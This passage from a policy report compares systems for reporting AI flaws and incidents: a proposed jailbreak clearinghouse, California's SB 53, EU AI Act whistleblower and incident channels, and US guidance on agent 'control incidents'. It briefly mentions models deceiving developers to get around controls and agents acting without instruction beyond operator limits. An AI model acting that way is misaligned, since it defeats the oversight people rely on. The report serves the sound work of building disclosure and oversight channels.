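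But if the clearinghouse wrongly rejects a report, all twelve companies miss it. If each company's own team reviewed the report, at least one would probably accept it and could warn the others. The clearinghouse would therefore have more reason than any single company to recheck a random sample of its rejections.

Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. They suggested using software to recognise reports with the same meaning. The software should still count how many people independently saw the problem, but count a report only once if it arrives from both the reporter and a database. FLARE-AI gives each report its own identifier, which should help prevent double counting.

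Somebody could also use the routing system to send false reports to dozens of organisations at once. Longpre and colleagues accept that the system needs access controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and want the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. That requirement conflicts with Longpre and Appel's proposal for anonymous reports, and it would exclude an employee who is afraid to give their name.

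One compromise would require reporters to identify themselves only when they submit the dangerous material itself. Child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested a similar division for sexual images of children, where even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The reporter would send the evidence to the proper authority and a version without it to FLARE-AI. An anonymous reporter could name the affected model and the type of weapon without supplying the prompt or the model's answer. But the recipient would find that version harder to check, so the anonymous reporter would still lose some credibility.

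A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals. The FLARE-AI form largely avoids this problem by not storing reports by default, but a clearinghouse couldn't do the same because its staff must keep each report while they grade it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that having no channel also leads to leaks, since frustrated researchers already publish jailbreaks on social media. Which danger is greater depends on how well the clearinghouse protects its files and how many researchers would use it instead of publishing.

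Google argues instead that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong solution. It relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this argument because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they received no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the technique they had used. Even if repairs are slow, Google could still confirm a report and record the flaw in the meantime.

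### California's two routes

Companies can change or ignore their own policies, but a law can require them to listen. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of the most powerful models. Digital Policy Alert gives 1 January 2026 as the date it takes effect.

The first route is an internal channel, which large developers must provide so that certain employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the Act. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the reporter is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company must also share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so middle managers can't lawfully withhold them.

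The monthly update should make it harder to leave a report unanswered, but the law sets no standard for the investigation. A company could probably comply by writing each month that it had investigated and found nothing.

The internal channel is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as the law defines them. A new member of the safety team can use it, but a contractor can't, and neither can a salesperson who learns of a danger from a customer. The channel therefore excludes many of the people whose warnings a company is most likely to discount.

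The second route is the California Office of Emergency Services. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must report critical safety incidents to this office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report to the office.

The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. This difference has a practical reason, since the public could send far more reports than the office can read, but it could lead the office into the feedback trap. From 2027 the office has to publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. If staff seldom read the public's reports, those figures will include few incidents that the public found. Reviewing a random sample of the public's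 reports would help to avoid this.

Most of the problems that users see would not qualify as critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to one patient would generally fall outside the definition.

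The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If its triage team dismisses a true warning, the company may never discover the incident, and so never report it to the state. Letting the public report to the office directly partly guards against this, but only if someone there reads the reports.

### Insiders and complainants in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies and more kinds of harm. Its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, opened a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. Eligible users include employees, contractors, shareholders and managers with a professional connection to a company within the office's remit, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous, write in any EU language and attach documents.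 They can also receive updates through it, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches whistleblower tool for AI Act*, so the AI Office can stay in contact with anonymous reporters.

The EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened before the law protected the people who used it. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that, from 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects them against retaliation. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that anyone who came forward earlier risked retaliation by their employer.

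As well as protecting reporters, the Directive sets rules for handling their reports. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within another three months. They must also follow up diligently, which the Directive defines as acting to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach. National authorities have similar duties, with up to six months for feedback in justified cases. If they receive too many reports, they may deal with the serious ones first.

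Reporters who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. This matters for safety warnings because someone who sees a danger early will often be unsure. But under the Directive, each country decides whether organisations must accept anonymous reports, and the deadlines apply to employers and national authorities, not to the AI Office.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaining to the European Commission when they think the model's maker has neglected certain duties, including incident reporting, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. They must sign the complaint and identify themselves. The Commission gives them a reference number and commits to examining the information. A small company may hesitate to complain about a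 supplier it can't do without.

Users and independent researchers can't use either route unless they have the right professional connection. They can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to investigate each one.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

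The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving their own systems. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so this duty currently has little practical effect. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

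A business that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Because the law requires these outside reports, the provider may give them more weight than an ordinary complaint.

The provider has to report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A stranger's first message will seldom establish either. On the earlier figures, a report with a 3 per cent chance of being right is well worth checking, but nobody would call the flaw reasonably likely. The provider can find out whether it has something to report only by checking, so the law also depends on good triage, and a provider that never checks may convince itself that it never became aware of anything.

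### The American guidance of October 2026

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It calls these systems "super intelligence" agents because an executive order directs agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

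The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and, in doing so, gets around its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Reporting near-misses lets staff raise problems before anyone is harmed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused the behaviour, the agencies don't treat it as primarily a control incident. An outsider who sees an agent misbehave may be unable to tell whether an attacker caused it, so a company should accept the report first and classify it later.

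The agencies recommend creating channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected third parties. A company that finds another firm's agents inside its systems would then know where to report it. The agencies also advise developers to agree on severity criteria beforehand, which leaves staff less room to judge a warning by its sender.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies that have had an incident to meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The guidance itself creates no duty to answer a reporter or to investigate.

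### Protecting a reporter and believing one

The rules differ most in what they require of the recipient.

| Rule | Who may report | Who must answer, and when | Must anyone investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal channel | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | The developer, monthly | The law assumes so, but sets no standard |
| SB 53, state office | Developers (who must) and the public | No deadline for a reply | The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's |
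| EU Whistleblower Directive | People with a work-related connection | The employer, within 7 days and then 3 months | Yes, the recipient must assess accuracy |
| AI Office's whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the company | The AI Office offers updates | At the office's discretion |
| EU complaints from companies that build on a model | Those companies | The Commission issues a reference number | The Commission examines the information |
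| EU serious incidents | Providers (who must) | The authority acts within 7 days | Yes, the provider |
| US guidance | Staff and affected third parties | Nobody | No |

Bans on retaliation and safe harbours make people more willing to report by protecting them, but a company can comply with both without reading the report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting, and CalMatters notes that an employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover legal fees. Safe harbours give outside researchers similar protection. These rules would have done little for the two OpenAI employees whose executives answered them and carried on with the tests.

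A law can require a manager to check a report and explain the decision, but it can't make the manager believe the report. For reports from people inside a company, the Whistleblower Directive comes closest to requiring such a check and explanation. A manager who already thinks the reporter is wrong may still check carelessly, and a rule that requires only a reply will rarely expose that.

Anonymity can protect a reporter but also make the report less convincing. Investigators confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones, partly because they can't always ask the reporter questions. The AI Office's secure inbox helps by allowing follow-up questions, and it also helps if the recipient can check the report's contents. If the recipient can do neither, the reporter's name is still protected, but the recipient has an easy reason to close the case.

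Nearly all duties to answer reports are owed to insiders. A user who reports a dangerous chatbot can write to the California office, which might not read the message, or complain to a European authority, which doesn't have to investigate. Whether the company replies depends mostly on its own policy, and more than a third of the companies in Piao and colleagues' study had no reporting channel.
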